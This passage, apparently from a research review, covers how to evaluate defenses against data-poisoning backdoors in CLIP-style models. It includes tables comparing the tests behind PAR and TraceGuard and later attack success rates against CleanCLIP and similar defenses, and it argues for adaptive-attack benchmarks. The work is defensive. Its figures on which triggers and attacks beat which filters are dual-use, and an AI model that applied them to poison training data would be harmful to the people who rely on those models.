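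The evaluation should also list what the attacker knew, as Li and colleagues do. Their only clearly successful attack varied just the wording of the Text-Guided Backdoor's target text and did not need access to the filter's encoder.

### The main defenses against these requirements

PAR and TraceGuard have the most detailed published tests among the cleaning methods and filters, so they are a fair standard for current practice.

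| Requirement | PAR | TraceGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended attack works | Yes, usually above 85% | In 17 of 19 attacks |
| Result after training | Yes | Yes, for all 19 attacks |
| Control for the size of the intervention | Yes, also run with CleanCLIP's learning-rate schedule | Random deletion, on seven attacks in all |
| Repeated runs | Three, on three attacks | Three for some controls and the adaptive tests, one for the ablations |
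| Several poisoning rates | Yes | Yes, with failures at low and high rates |
| Several encoders | Four | Five, with large drops in recall |
| Unpoisoned case | Yes | Yes |
| Rivals tuned | Yes, on one attack | Published settings |
| Return of the backdoor | Re-poisoning only | Not tested |
| Source of the settings | Declared | Not declared |
| Adaptive attack that stays strong | No | One of three attacks |

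Neither paper meets the requirement in every row. The TraceGuard paper reports the method's failures unusually openly, and much of the evidence against the method comes from the paper's appendix. PAR's most serious gap is in the last row, because no one has published an attack that includes PAR's loss in its objective.

Most other defenses have had less thorough tests, and their results often look different in a later paper:

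| Defense | In the designers' tests | In a later test |
|---|---|---|
| CleanCLIP | 17% ASR for a patch on OpenAI's CLIP | 62.3% for a striped patch |
| CleanerCLIP | 17.85% for BadCLIP | 96.32% for BadCLIP++, with a lighter setup |
| Density filter | Most attacks below 1% ASR | 7.41% of poisons found on average |
| InverTune | 0.49% for BadCLIP | Wrong target class when the trigger covers the whole image |

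The later result is worse in every row, but that doesn't prove the designers were careless. Later groups can choose an attack they know will succeed, and they have a reason to make rival methods look weak, or at least no strong reason to tune them well. The gap between 89.60% and 40.1% shows how much that can matter. But a defense that only its own designers have tested, such as GARD, deserves the same caution.

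### What a cheaper benchmark can show

Reporting the full list takes a lot of compute. Three attacks, two encoders, three poisoning rates and three runs make 54 combinations. A filter needs four trained models for each: one on the unfiltered data, one on the filtered data, one after random deletion and one with every poison removed. Carlini and Terzis needed roughly 100 GPU-hours for each attack on three million pairs. At that rate, the 216 models would take 21,600 GPU-hours, not counting the work of designing an adaptive attack. Singh and colleagues saved compute by fine-tuning existing models to poison them, and Li and colleagues used about 100,000 pairs for most of their image-text attacks.

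A benchmark of fixed attacks takes much less compute, because researchers can share the poisoned datasets and models. Screening filters takes even less, because there is no victim model to train. On a corpus of about 100,000 pairs, the main stages of TraceGuard took between half an hour and an hour. That is fast enough to measure recall and the number of clean pairs lost on dozens of attacks, then pick the few that deserve full training runs.

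What the benchmark can prove is one-sided. If $B$ is the set of attacks in the benchmark and $A$ the set of all attacks open to the attacker, then

$$\max_{a\in B}\text{ASR}(a)\;\le\;\max_{a\in A}\text{ASR}(a)$$

The benchmark's worst result is a lower bound on the damage a determined attacker could do. If that figure is high, the defense is vulnerable in the setting tested, but a low figure does not rule out a stronger attack. The benchmark average is not a reliable estimate of expected damage, because nobody knows how often each attack will occur.

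A fixed test is the right one for threats that don't adapt, such as the accidental birthday-cake backdoor in Conceptual Captions. Someone who poisoned a dataset years ago and no longer controls the images can't respond to a new filter either. Fixed tests also work well for measuring how much accuracy a defense takes away from an unpoisoned model, because that loss doesn't depend on any attacker.

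Benchmarks work best when they permanently include each successful adaptive attack. The stripes, triangles and text that defeated CleanCLIP are very easy to reproduce, so researchers can test any new cleaning method against them from the start.
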